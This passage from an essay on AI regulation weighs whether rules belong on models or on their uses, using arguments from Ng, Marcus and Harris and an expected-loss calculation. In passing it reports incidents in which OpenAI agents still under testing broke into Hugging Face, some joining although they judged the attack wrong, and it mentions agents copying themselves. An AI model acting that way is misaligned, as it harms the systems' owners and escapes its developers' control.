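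Ng therefore does not think punishing users is enough, since rules for medical devices apply before anyone gets hurt. He objects to putting the rules on the model. Some legal scholars partly agree. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend regulating mainly by use and impact, with sparing use of technical measures such as a model's size. But they want rules to cover the whole chain of risk.

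In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies to Ng that explosives also have good and bad uses, and that governments control how companies make and sell them. He adds that if the developer does not pay for a disaster costing half a billion dollars, society will. But explosives have far fewer uses than AI, so society loses much less by restricting them. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, and anyone can find one that suits the policy they already prefer. It is more useful to ask which differences between a motor and an AI model should change the rule.

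One difference is that the same AI system covers every use. Jeremie Harris, who runs the AI security company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that regulating a general-purpose model one use at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole", according to openparliament.ca. Electricity also has countless uses, and regulators still deal with toasters and hospital equipment separately, which weakens his argument. Harris applied it only to the most extreme risks and wanted rules on uses for the rest.

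His argument is stronger if it is about what else an attacker needs. Someone building a guided bomb needs explosives as well as a motor, and explosives are hard to buy legally, so the government can leave the motor unregulated. Someone making a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so rules on uses can be very effective there. But for some cyberattacks, as in the attack on HAWK, the model supplies most of what was scarce, and the attacker otherwise needs only an ordinary computer. The attack might be over before a regulator could identify the use.

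Another difference is that software is almost free to copy, while a factory has to build each motor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* warns that agents might soon copy themselves and delegate tasks to the copies. This would let one person do work that used to need thousands of willing helpers. But each copy needs computing power, which costs money, and defenders can make copies too. Governments have also never required a licence to write ordinary software, which is just as easy to copy.

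Safety researchers also stress that agents, unlike motors, act. *Law-Following AI* calls agents "a new type of actor", which can do things that would be illegal if a person did them. This is a good reason to regulate agents, but Ng could answer that an agent such as Muse or Dots is a product, and so a use of the technology. The argument is also barely relevant to deliberate misuse, where the user has chosen the harm.

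The incidents of 2026 are a bigger problem for the distinction itself. In his Senate statement, Ng said that a system being tested in a company's data centre, which no customer can use yet, is still only a technology, "essentially a piece of math". OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they broke into Hugging Face, so rules that applied only once a product was finished would have taken effect too late.

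The two sides' dispute over these analogies reflects a disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. In his statement, Ng roughly estimates the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a century. He assumes less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other systems fail to stop it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it gains the means. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. He calls the calculation hypothetical and admits that some assumptions are debatable.

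At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so even Ng's tiny probability implies an expected loss of $8 billion over the century. That would justify some precautions, but not very expensive ones. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $8 trillion. The break-ins weaken one of Ng's reasons for a low figure, which was that advanced systems already know by default that people want them to obey the law. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway, although this does not show that any AI wants to kill people.

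Ng has since shifted his position slightly. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) accepts that models which find software flaws pose a "legitimate risk" while defenders catch up, and he supports developers voluntarily sharing their most capable models with the government. He still opposes holding developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. But a government that examines a model's ability to find flaws is examining the technology itself, whatever products companies later build with it, and nobody thinks electric motors are worth examining in that way.
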